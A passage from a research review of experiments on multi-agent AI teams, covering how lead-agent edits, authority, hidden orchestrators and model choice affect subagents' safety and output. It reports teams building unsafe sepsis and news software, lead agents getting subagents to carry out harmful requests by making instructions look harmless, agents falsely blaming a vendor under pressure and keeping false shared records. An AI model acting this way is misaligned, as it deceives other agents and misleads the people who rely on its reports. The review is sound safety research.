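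These experiments compare one agent with many. None of them changes only the lead agent, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of changing a lead. Suppose a developer edits a lead's prompt, and the lead starts to delegate a job it used to do itself, or to split a job it used to give to one subagent. There may then be no agent considering the whole problem, so a constraint may be lost even though the edit doesn't mention it and the subagents haven't changed.

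### Making one agent responsible for the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, comes closer to testing a change to the lead. It ran the two software tasks with five Claude models. A project manager divided each task among eight coders, who could not message one another, and the basic version had no review. Each combination of model and set-up had about 30 runs.

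For sepsis, the safety score was the share of sepsis cases the software caught. The task required a score of at least 95% at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of those 28, so even if the software treated no one else, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. For news, the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

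The gap appeared again, but its size varied by model and task. With Opus 4.1, single agents led by 15 percentage points on the news task, close to what Shen and colleagues had found, but by only 5 points on the sepsis task. On that task, the lead was 1 point with Sonnet 4.6, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and nearly 60 with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The gap had nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, but this did not continue in later models, and a model with a small gap on one task could have a large gap on the other.

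Srinivasan and colleagues then tried four ways to close the gap. Two added an instruction to the project manager's prompt. One told it to appoint a coder as the safety authority, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file. The other told it to write down the system's safety requirements before dividing the work, and all the coders received this document. The third combined these two instructions, and the fourth gave all nine agents a group chat. The table shows how many more of the sepsis cases each set-up caught than the basic team, in percentage points.

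| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety authority | Safety document | Authority and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |

Only the combination worked reliably across the models. Asking the project manager to appoint a safety authority raised the share of cases caught by 79 percentage points with Mythos Preview but did nothing with Opus 4.1. So an edit to the lead can greatly change what a team builds, but the effect depends heavily on the model. The edits added explicit safety instructions, so these results are not evidence that a slight rewording would have such an effect.

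In the news task, averaged over the five models, single agents scored 12.4 points higher on safety than the basic team. The combination raised the team's score by 8.5 points, closing about two-thirds of that gap, while the safety authority alone added 1.5 points. No list could meet the misinformation target, regardless of views, because only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine, so any list of 50 had to contain at least 10% misinformation.

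Srinivasan and colleagues also tried peer review, dedicated reviewers and review by the project manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. In another test, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem it noticed. None of these more obvious remedies consistently closed the gap. The last result suggests that it isn't enough for every coder to know about the safety goal. Giving one coder the job of protecting that goal worked better, at least in the sepsis task.

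To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each run's transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete system on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. In the sepsis task, basic teams did these things less often than single agents. When the researchers controlled for the three behaviours in a regression, the average gap shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9. They call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present.

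The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the changes worked. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned teams to the different set-ups at random, but they did not control which teams tested their system. They also told Sonnet 4.6 the final result of each run before it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its labels, though it had to support each one with a quotation. For news, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. The safety document hardly affected testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

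More caution isn't always an improvement. Software that treats every patient catches all the sepsis cases, so either better diagnosis or more treatment can raise the safety score. With Mythos Preview, teams with both changes caught about 25 percentage points more of the cases than a single agent. A developer who made the same edit to a lead would also need to check for downsides such as unnecessary treatment.

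The approach also helped in the consultancy tasks, where Srinivasan and colleagues added an ethics lead who stood outside the chain of delegation and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the ethics lead alone raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Opus 4.7 also had a gap in some of these tests, but the other three models had smaller gaps.

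### Tests by other groups

Both studies share authors and found their gaps in Claude models, so independent replications would be valuable. One informal replication, Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, describes a simulated organisation whose agents drifted into keeping false shared records, while a single agent in the same scenario, with the same random seeds, did not. The post suggests that agents tend not to go beyond the job descriptions in their prompts, which resembles Srinivasan and colleagues' explanation.

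Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, tested six models from different companies on 49 openly harmful requests. A lead received each request and could pass work to one subagent, which saw only the lead's instructions. For four of the six models, the pair fully carried out more of the requests than a single agent did. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 31% to 78%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell from 20% to 4%, and with Kimi K2.5 it fell slightly. The result for Claude is consistent with the gaps in the software tasks, because a subagent can recognise and refuse an openly harmful instruction but has no reason to refuse a subtask that looks harmless.

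Part of the rise for DeepSeek came from a passage in the lead's prompt that pressured it to complete the task. When Ying and colleagues removed that passage and left the subagent unchanged, the share fell from 78% to 47%. In a separate test, they kept the pressure and warned the lead that it would be held responsible for whatever its subagent did. DeepSeek's share then fell to 22%, a drop far too large to be chance. GPT-5's share rose from 37% to 53%, but that is only eight more requests out of 49 and could be chance. Ying and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 responded to the warning by making its instructions look more harmless, so that the subagent was less likely to object.

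## How the lead agent's authority and visibility affect subagents

A subagent may act on a message because of what it contains or because of who sent it. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, an outdated notice spread much further from a supervisor than from a worker. But a supervisor also writes to more agents, so the result doesn't show that workers gave its messages more weight. To study authority on its own, an experimenter has to keep the agents and their work the same and change only what the lead may demand or who appears to have sent the message.

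### The power to demand a revision

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, an experiment from Leiden University, compared teams whose lead could reject work with teams whose lead could only comment. Each team had a lead, called the manager, and four subagents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic. One team of each kind wrote a business report about each of 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews, which made 86 runs. The subagents had the same prompts and tools in both kinds of team. The experimenters filled the roles at random from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the same assignment for both reports on a laptop.

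A manager with the power to reject could return work at most twice in a run, with instructions on what to fix. The subagent faced no penalty for ignoring those instructions. Five LLM judges then scored the reports from 1 to 5 for utility and clarity. Utility covered the recommendations, the explanation of product faults and the strategic depth, while clarity covered structure, coherence and conciseness.

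Teams without the power scored higher on both. The researchers express the size of the gap as Cohen's d, which for paired data is

d = (mean of the differences) / (standard deviation of the differences)

Each difference is the score of the team without the power minus the score of the team with it, for the same laptop. For utility, d was 0.42, and for clarity it was 0.34. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.42 means that the team without the power scores higher on about two laptops in three. The differences were small in points, however. Average utility was 4.72 without the power and 4.62 with it, and the gap in clarity was also about 0.09 points on the five-point scale. d is moderate only because the differences varied little from laptop to laptop.

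Teams with the power also used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". A report of about 1,000 words had six hedging words instead of four.

The extra hedging appeared during revision. In teams with the power, the writer's first draft had 3.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 3.3 in the other teams' reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 31 runs in which the writer produced a second draft, the rate rose from 3.5 to 5.4. Little else changed in revision, as the typical revised draft kept 88% of the previous text and was about 30 words longer.

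The evidence that revision also lowered quality is less direct, because the comparison of first drafts covered hedging, length and vocabulary but not the judges' scores. In 11 runs the manager never asked for a revision, and those reports scored slightly higher than the other team's, though 11 pairs are too few to be conclusive. Each request for revision was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity, but only 0.07 when the three runs with a third request are excluded. Managers probably send back weaker drafts more often, which would produce this pattern even if revision did no harm.

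The researchers attribute the hedging to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to whoever criticises it. But writers in teams with the power may have softened their claims because of the critic's doubts, whoever ordered the revision. In all 31 runs with a second draft, the critic had already reviewed the first one, using a tool that compared claims with the source data and labelled some of them unverified. In teams without the power, the run ended after the critic's review, so the writer never acted on it. Softening an unsupported claim is also the right thing to do, and the researchers acknowledge that a list of hedging words can't distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion.

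The manager with the power also read the team's whole record after each step, while the other read only the latest output. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of authority.

A further weakness is that the judges often disagreed about how good a report was. All five favoured the teams without the power on utility, but the clarity result loses statistical significance if any one of three particular judges is left out. Two people also compared the reports about 20 laptops without knowing which team wrote each one. One preferred the report from the team without the power in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19, excluding one tie, for a total of 21 out of 39.

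The experiment did not test the claim in the paper's abstract that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work. The laptops' specifications were the only facts in the reports with a known right answer, and 85 of the 86 reports got every one right, so a manager had almost nothing to correct. The claim is based on a comparison with other researchers' studies, in which hierarchies did better on questions with short, checkable answers. The Leiden researchers propose testing it by having a failed check, rather than the manager's opinion, trigger the revision.

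### The same claim from a powerful sender and a weak one

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) separated authority from revision by keeping the wording of a claim the same and changing who made it. An agent had to report the cause of a technical incident. A colleague, always played by GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly blamed an outside vendor, although records that the agent could open pointed to an internal cause. Depending on the run, the colleague was a vice-president with control over the agent's staffing and performance rating, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent without a title. Ten models played the agent writing the report, in 480 runs.

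The agents publicly blamed the vendor in 20% of runs when the claim came from the vice-president and in 1.7% when it came from the intern. Most of the difference seems to come from agents checking the vice-president's claim less often. When the vice-president made the claim, 26 of 120 agents opened none of the records, compared with 3 of 120 when the intern made it. Agents that opened at least one record almost never blamed the vendor, whoever had made the claim.

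The effect depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.20 Reasoning blamed the vendor in 8 of its 12 runs with the vice-president, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K2.6 never did.

Ma and colleagues ran 48 more trials to test whether the colleague's title or power over the agent affected the error rate. Telling the agent that the colleague controlled its staffing and evaluation raised the rate by 25 percentage points, but calling the colleague a vice-president instead of an engineer did not raise it. With so few trials, the 25-point rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

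Other experiments did find effects of labels alone. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), agents with authoritative roles swayed a group discussion even when the researchers controlled what was said, and roles that suggested expertise had more influence than roles with formal power. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a cue about an agent's authority led later agents to abandon plans that met the required standards. These results may be compatible with the 48 trials, because a label that suggests expertise is a stronger reason to believe a claim than a higher rank within the same department.

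The vice-president in Ma and colleagues' study was not a lead agent, and the agent writing the report was supposed to reach its own conclusion, whereas a subagent is usually supposed to do what its lead tells it. The result matters most for subagents whose job is to check something. A subagent told to confirm the lead's conclusion may open fewer sources than one given an open question. A possible remedy is to require a check against the evidence. When Ma and colleagues added an independent check before the report became official, none of 20 new runs with one model blamed the vendor.

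### When directing a discussion helps

A lead can also decide whether a group keeps discussing a question or stops. *Leadership as Coordination Control* tested this with leaders that were fixed rules in code, so their effects can't come from status or persuasive wording. Three agents first answered a question independently. The rule then determined what each agent had to do next and when the discussion ended. Every leader started from the same recorded first answers, so the difference between the final result and a majority vote on those answers shows what the leader added.

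The "transactional" leader told agents outside the majority to revise their answers and stopped as soon as two of the three agreed. The "transformational" leader gave the group a shared goal and each agent a different line of reasoning to explore. The "situational" leader reopened the discussion when the agents disagreed, or when they agreed but their reasons seemed to conflict. Otherwise it behaved like the transactional one.

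The study tested three open models, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 4 31B, on four sets of questions. The transactional leader stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the vote in all 12 combinations of model and question set, because two of the three agents usually agreed at once and left it nothing to do. Only two of the 36 comparisons between a leader and the vote showed a significant gain, both for Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms. The situational leader added 8.7 points and the transformational leader 5.7. Of these two gains, only the situational leader's was still significant when compared with an ordinary discussion without a leader, at 8.0 points.

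A leader's gain over the vote has two parts:

gain = P(vote wrong) × recovery − P(vote right) × breakage

Recovery is the share of wrong majority votes that the leader's discussion corrects, and breakage is the share of right ones that it overturns. For Llama 4 Scout on social norms, the vote was wrong in 172 of 300 runs, and the situational leader corrected 49 of them. The vote was right in the other 128, and the leader overturned 23 of them. The net gain is (49 − 23)/300, or 8.7 percentage points.

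A leader doesn't necessarily help when the first vote is unreliable. Gemma's first vote on social norms was wrong about as often as Llama's, but the situational leader corrected only 4% of Gemma's wrong votes and turned 8% of its right ones wrong. On hard competition mathematics, ordinary discussion corrected many wrong answers without a leader, and it did better than every leader with all three models.

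The study also removed individual actions from the leaders. Without the power to demand revisions, the transactional leader did just as well on the main question sets, because it had hardly ever used that power. On the mathematics problems, where first answers differed more, Llama and Gemma each scored 8 points lower without it. Extra revision can therefore improve answers even when the leader demanding it only compares answers with the majority's, without verifying them. Removing the shared goal from the transformational leader lowered Llama's accuracy on social norms from 48.3% to 45.3% but had little effect on most other sets.

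In another test, a version of the situational leader reopened discussions at random, about as often as the original did. With Llama on social-norm questions, this version scored 47.7%, compared with 51.7% for the original and 43.0% for ordinary discussion. About half of the gain may come from reopening discussions at all, rather than choosing the right ones to reopen. The gap between the two versions is small enough to be due to chance.

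The version closest to a real lead agent used the same language model as the agents, read their answers and wrote guidance to each of them in its own words. With Gemma, accuracy on all four question sets was 5.7 to 8.3 points lower with this lead than with a simple vote and no lead. On the social norms questions, the lead turned 24% of the correct majorities wrong and corrected less than 2% of the wrong ones. It made no significant difference with the other two models.

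The agents worked in small groups and answered the same question, without tools or separate subtasks, and the models were much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The only gain over ordinary discussion came from one model on one set of questions. The study therefore presents its account of when leaders help as a hypothesis.

### A lead that the subagents don't know about

A developer could make a lead's messages look to subagents like automatic notices. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, compared groups with a visible lead, a hidden lead or no lead in 365 runs. Each group had five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. A visible lead shared summaries of the discussion under its own name. A hidden lead's summaries appeared at the same points but were presented as updates to "team policy",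 and the other agents did not know that it was coordinating them. In half the conditions, every agent's prompt began with a long set of ethical instructions.

In 180 of the runs, the agents lived in a fictional facility where an automated system made increasingly coercive demands, eventually telling them to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. The agents could speak to the group, whisper to particular members or write private text that only the researcher saw.

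Fukui counted how much of the agents' activity was private writing, how many words from a list of protective language they used, and how many from a list of sexual content. The main measure combines the three counts:

index = z(share of private writing) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Here z is the number of standard deviations a run lies above or below the average of all runs. Fukui calls the result the dissociation index. In the runs with ethical instructions, it averaged 0.65 with a hidden lead, −0.34 with a visible lead and −0.08 without a lead. The gap between hidden and visible leads is about one standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

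In psychiatry, dissociation means a disconnection from one's own thoughts, feelings or surroundings, which the index can't measure. The study's second index, for "collective pathology", also adds the share of private writing but reverses the signs of the two word counts. It too was highest with hidden leads. Private writing is the only component that raises both indices, so the solid finding is that groups with a hidden lead wrote more of their text in private.

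The word counts themselves provide little support for the title's claim that hidden leads suppress protective behaviour. In the runs with ethical instructions, the whole group averaged about 28 protective words per agent with a hidden lead, 30 with a visible lead and 31 without a lead.

Much of the private writing came from the lead. In the same runs, 44% of a hidden lead's actions were private, compared with 22% of a visible lead's. But the hidden lead's prompt described it as a behind-the-scenes coordinator whose existence the members didn't know about and whose statements they couldn't directly see. These instructions gave it little reason to address the group, so its private writing looks like ordinary compliance with its role.

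The effect on the other agents is harder to dismiss. Private writing made up 11% of their actions with a hidden lead, 5% with a visible one and 6% without a lead. The agents under a hidden lead had the same role prompts as those in the groups without a lead, so their instructions can't explain the difference between those groups. The policy updates might explain it. The story involved an automated system that issues orders, so the agents may have taken an unsigned change of policy for another of its orders and become more guarded. An experimenter could test this by sending similar updates from a script to a group without a lead. If private writing still rose, the cause would be the form of the messages rather than a hidden authority.

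Fukui registered the study's hypotheses on 15 March 2026, a day after collecting the data for these discussions, and states that the analysis began only after registration. The registered hypotheses included the comparison of the index between hidden and visible leads, but not the comparisons of private writing between leads and the other agents, or between those agents and groups without a lead.

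The other 185 runs tested whether the arrangement affected ordinary work. The groups reviewed a software specification, which in 125 runs contained a contradiction, a security hole and a privacy problem. Every group in those runs found at least one of the three errors, whether its lead was visible, hidden or absent, and the groups missed only three errors in total. The keyword scoring was generous, since all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors also contained at least one keyword. However, words related to the contradiction and the security hole appeared several times as often when those errors were present, so the groups were probably finding those two.

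Fukui concludes that testing only the agents' output can miss distortions in their internal states. But the private writing and the error detection come from different tasks, and the hidden lead may not have caused any such distortion during the code review. The ethical instructions affected some measures more clearly than the type of lead did. They reduced the use of words associated with weighing alternatives by about one standard deviation, whether the lead was visible, hidden or absent.

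### Telling authority apart from its side effects

The drop in checking that Ma and colleagues found is the best evidence that authority itself changes an agent's behaviour, because the claim stayed the same and no agent had to revise anything. In the Leiden experiment, the extra hedging came from revision, and a manager that never used its power made no measurable difference. The hidden lead's role instructions best explain its private writing.

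A modified version of the Leiden experiment could separate the effect of authority from the effect of revision. Every writer would receive the critic's review and write a second draft. In half of the teams the manager would order the revision, and in the other half the software would pass on the same review without comment. If hedging rose equally in both halves, the extra draft would be the cause. If it rose more under the manager's orders, authority would be at least part of the cause.

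If a developer adds a sentence to a lead's prompt that allows it to reject work, and the subagents' reports become more cautious, the cause could be the extra revision or the lead's authority, and each calls for a different change. If the extra revision is the cause, politer wording won't help, and the developer should limit when the lead can ask for another draft. If authority is the cause, it may be enough for the lead to phrase its criticism as a question for the subagent to check.

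## Whether the lead agent's model or the subagents' models matter more

Developers often have to decide whether the lead agent or the subagents get the stronger, more expensive model. Results from published experiments seem to conflict on which matters more. In some, the lead's model matters more, in at least one the subagents' models do, and in another the answer depends on the measure.

To compare the roles fairly, an experimenter can take a strong and a weak model and try both in each role. Write S(strong, weak) for the score of a team with a strong lead and weak subagents, and so on. The average benefit of a strong lead is

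L = ½ × [S(strong, weak) − S(weak, weak) + S(strong, strong) − S(weak, strong)]

and the average benefit of strong subagents is

U = ½ × [S(weak, strong) − S(weak, weak) + S(strong, strong) − S(strong, weak)]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

L − U = S(strong, weak) − S(weak, strong)

Comparing the two mixed teams is therefore enough to show which role matters more. The experimenter still needs the all-weak and all-strong teams to measure each benefit and to find out whether a strong lead helps more when the subagents are strong too.

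### Reasoning in the lead or in the subagents

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a lead agent with three subagents: one to search the web, one to write and run code, and one to read files. All the agents ran on Qwen3 models from 2025. The researchers switched reasoning on or off separately in each role. With reasoning on, a model writes out its thinking before it acts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when every agent used a model with 8 billion parameters.

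| Which agents reason | GAIA (research with tools) | GPQA (hard science questions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MuSiQue (facts from several documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| Subagents only | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Lead only | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
| All | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 |

On GAIA, the formulas give reasoning a benefit of almost 10 percentage points in the lead and about 2.5 in the subagents. One GAIA question was about a character's reply to a remark in an online video. Without reasoning, the lead called a nonexistent video tool 15 times and ran out of turns. With reasoning, it sent out one web search, which found the line.

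The bigger gains on GPQA and AIME are weak evidence that reasoning helps a model lead a team, because the reasoning lead mostly answered alone. It made no calls to subagents on AIME, and its calls on GPQA fell from 72 to 5. On MuSiQue, where the lead still had to send out many searches, reasoning raised the score by 3 points whether the lead or the subagents used it.

Żywot and colleagues also varied the size of the subagents' models under the 8-billion-parameter lead. With a reasoning lead, the team scored 23.0% on GAIA with subagents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0% with 8 billion and 23.6% with 32 billion, a difference of one question out of 165. When the lead did not reason, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%.

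The reasoning lead still needed its subagents, since removing the web searcher lowered its GAIA score from 23.0% to 13.3%. But in each call, the subagent received a short task and replied once, with no chance to follow up on what it had found. A larger model can't do much better than a small one in such a narrow job.

Żywot and colleagues' results support the claim that the lead's reasoning drives performance, which is narrower than their conclusion that its capacity does. They report that replacing the 8-billion-parameter lead with one of 32 billion brought only moderate gains, less than switching on reasoning in the smaller lead. When all the agents reasoned and the subagents had 8 billion parameters, the larger lead scored 21.2% and the smaller one 24.8%.

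### Strong and weak models in each role

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of ways to organise agents. In one part of the study, teams of a lead and three subagents mixed strong and weak models from the same company. The teams answered 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, which require information from several websites. The table shows the percentage they got right.

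| Strong and weak model | Strong lead, weak subagents | Weak lead, strong subagents | Strong model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37 | 42 | 43 or 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 | 23 | 37 |

Teams with strong subagents and a weak lead did better than teams with a strong lead and weak subagents for all three companies, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the subagents' capability matters more. But the margins are only two, five and five questions. Over 300 answers each, the teams with strong subagents were right 28.7% of the time and the teams with a strong lead 24.7%. The standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

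The loss from weakening either role is much clearer. With the OpenAI and Google models, using the weak model in one role, whether lead or subagent, lowered the score by 13 to 19 points. For Claude, the paper gives two inconsistent scores for the all-strong team, so it is unclear whether mixing the models hurt or helped.

A team with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the lead and GPT-5 as the subagents scored 17%, about half of what each model scored when it filled both roles. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, and a different prompt might have helped this pair work together. The result still suggests that a developer can't predict a team's score by rating each model separately.

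The evidence from the two studies therefore conflicts less than their conclusions do. Żywot and colleagues have good evidence that reasoning in a small lead agent helps on GAIA, but not that a larger lead agent helps. Kim and colleagues have no clear evidence that either role matters more. Their subagents also had more to do, because each could take three steps per round for up to five rounds and so could react to what it found.

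If that difference explains why subagent size had no effect under a reasoning lead on GAIA, then better subagents should help when they work over many steps, even under a capable lead. Results from Feng and colleagues' system, in which subagents can ask the lead for help, fit this prediction. Under the same lead, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the subagents raised success by 6 points on GAIA and by about 8 on both GAIA2 and SWE-bench Verified. Any one of these gains could be luck, but all three together probably aren't. That comparison did not include the same swap in the lead, so it can't show which role's model matters more.

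It is also the newest of these comparisons. The experiments in this section that swap models between roles or test many leads with the same subagents all used models from 2025 or earlier.

### How closely subagents follow the plan

In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) tested many more pairings, using a system that manages the energy use of buildings. A lead plans the work for 11 specialist subagents, which have 72 tools for jobs such as changing a heating system's settings or running a simulation. They tried five models in each role: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. They tested all 25 pairings on 53 requests with three ways of planning, for a total of 3,975 runs.

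The lead's model largely determined accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini as the lead, accuracy stayed above 90% whichever kind of specialist it led, while better specialists helped little under a weak lead. Jiang and colleagues explain that the lead assigns the tasks and sets their order, so even a capable specialist fails if it is given the wrong task.

The accuracy measure also favours the lead. It combines scores for choosing the right subagents, putting the steps in the right order, choosing the right tools and filling in the right values. In two of the three planning methods, the lead makes all these decisions and writes them into the plan, so the specialists mainly carry them out. The result could be different if the subagents had to interpret conflicting web pages.

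A larger lead model did not always perform better. Across the benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed completely in 49.3% of cases, compared with 45.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The 30-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse than Gemma 2 9B, partly because it was more likely to time out or crash on the researchers' hardware.

The way the lead planned made a large difference. In one method, the lead read the full descriptions of all the tools and wrote a complete plan at once. In another, it first chose tools from a list of names, then read only those tools' descriptions and filled in the details. Averaged over all the pairings, the share of required tools that the system used rose from 22% with the first method to 69% with the second. The models and the specialists' tools stayed the same, so this is a strong example of a change to the lead altering what subagents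 do. However, the change was larger than a rewording, and the improvement is easy to explain because the first method gave the lead many irrelevant descriptions to read.

Jiang and colleagues also measured plan adherence, the share of cases in which a subagent follows the lead's plan. If a subagent does not follow the plan, editing the lead to change the plan will not change what the subagent does. Subagents followed the plan in 82.7% of the 2,650 runs with detailed plans. Adherence was 86.6% when the subagent's model was smaller than the lead's and roughly 79% when it was larger. Switching the subagents to larger models may therefore make them slightly less responsive to the lead.

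Specialists left out a tool that the plan called for in 59% of the deviations. Accuracy averaged 52.5% in the runs that followed the plan and about 26 points less in the others. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the specialists' own reasoning generally does harm, but their data can't distinguish the effects of reasoning from failures to carry out the plan. Leaving out a required tool automatically lowers the accuracy score, and a weak model may leave one out because it can't write a valid call, not because of its reasoning. When specialists kept the planned tools and changed only the values, accuracy was about 10 points higher than in the runs that followed the plan. The gain was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that some freedom over details can help.

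### The same subagents under different leads

*Recognize Your Orchestrator*, the study that attributed most failures to the lead, tested the effect of the lead's model directly by trying about 25 models as the lead of the same seven subagents. The subagents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and each team attempted 679 tasks such as data analysis and report writing. The share of tasks completed ranged from 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1 as the lead to 44.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a sixfold difference. The study did not vary the subagents' models, so it doesn't show whether they matter less than the lead's.

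The researchers also describe two styles of lead, based on how certain each lead was about which subagent to call next. They measured this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the lead calls subagent i next. H is 0 if the lead is sure of its choice, and 2 if it is equally likely to call any of four subagents. They then fitted a curve to show how H changes over the steps t of a run:

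H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term is a wave that fades as the lead settles on an approach. A sets its size, ω how fast it swings, γ how quickly it fades and φ where it starts. The second term grows slowly, at a rate set by β, as the lead's context fills with reports. H₀ is a constant.

"Oscillatory-aggressive" leads, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Max, explore widely at first and switch quickly between ideas, while "smooth-conservative" leads, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, change course more gradually. The fitted ω was 3.42 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 92% of first steps right but only 22% of second steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 40–55% of third and fourth steps right.

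The styles are useful descriptions, but they don't predict which lead will succeed. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have opposite styles, yet they completed 29.7% and 29.3% of the tasks. The curve is also less informative than it looks, because it has six adjustable parameters and the main fits cover only six steps, so it could closely match almost any pattern.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* contradicts Żywot and colleagues on one point, finding that leads did worse when they reasoned more. The researchers call this a "reasoning trap". When they switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort, the share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2% and token use fell by about 69%. Qwen3-Max also did better with reasoning off. They attribute this to the lead's own reasoning crowding out the instructions and reports in its context.

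Both results may be right, because the studies differ in the amount of reasoning, in what the lead reads and in what counts as success. Żywot and colleagues gave a small lead a short summary of earlier steps and scored only its final answer. In the other study, large models read long logs from several subagents, and less reasoning improved the share of correct steps. The researchers had built those tasks by working backwards from a known answer to a fixed series of steps. A lead that works something out for itself might therefore lose credit for skipping a step, and Żywot and colleagues saw reasoning leads solve problems without calling the appropriate tool. Reasoning can't hurt every lead, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful lead in the other study, is a reasoning model.

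When the lead can choose among several models for its subagents, an experimenter would have to assign the subagents in advance to isolate the effect of the lead. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that leads, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, gave subagents from their own model family about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even share. Replacing a GPT lead with a Kimi lead could therefore also move work from GPT subagents to Kimi ones.

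### Managers and workers in a game

All these studies measure success at a task. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, measured cooperation instead. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so agent i earns

(20 − cᵢ) + 1.6 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅) / 5

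where cᵢ is its contribution. An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes and does best for itself by giving nothing, but the group earns most if everyone gives everything. One agent is the manager. It sees what each worker gave and can spend tokens to reward or punish.

Seyedin and colleagues had a manager from one model family lead four workers from another. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and ran each pairing twice for 20 rounds. They counted an agent as cooperating in a round if it gave anything.

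| Manager | Workers | Cooperation | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Grok | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok | Claude | 100% | 19.9 |
| Qwen | Claude | 100% | 10.0 |
| Grok | Qwen | 95% | 19.0 |
| Claude | Qwen | 92.5% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 91.2% | 13.4 |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the workers' model determines whether they cooperate, while the manager's model affects how much they give. Their conclusion about whether workers cooperate depends on a measure that counts a gift of one token the same as a gift of 20. Measured by tokens given, the manager's model mattered more. Claude workers gave twice as much under a Grok manager as under a Qwen manager, and Qwen workers gave 5.6 tokens more under Grok than under GPT-4o. Changing the workers' model under the same manager changed the amount given by less than two tokens.

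The manager may also have affected cooperation. When the manager and workers were all Qwen agents, cooperation was 56–76%, compared with 91–95% when Qwen workers had managers from other model families.

None of the managers in the table spent anything on rewards or punishments, so they must have influenced the workers in other ways, perhaps through their messages, their own contributions or the possibility of punishment.

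Two runs per pairing are very few for a game whose results vary so much. Seyedin and colleagues tested groups without a manager or communication in two separate experiments. Gemini agents cooperated in 96% of cases in one and 55.5% in the other, and DeepSeek agents in 64% and 97%. The players also pursued their own earnings, whereas a subagent normally has no reason to hold back effort from its lead, so the game is more relevant to systems whose agents have competing goals than to an ordinary research team.

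### Training only the lead

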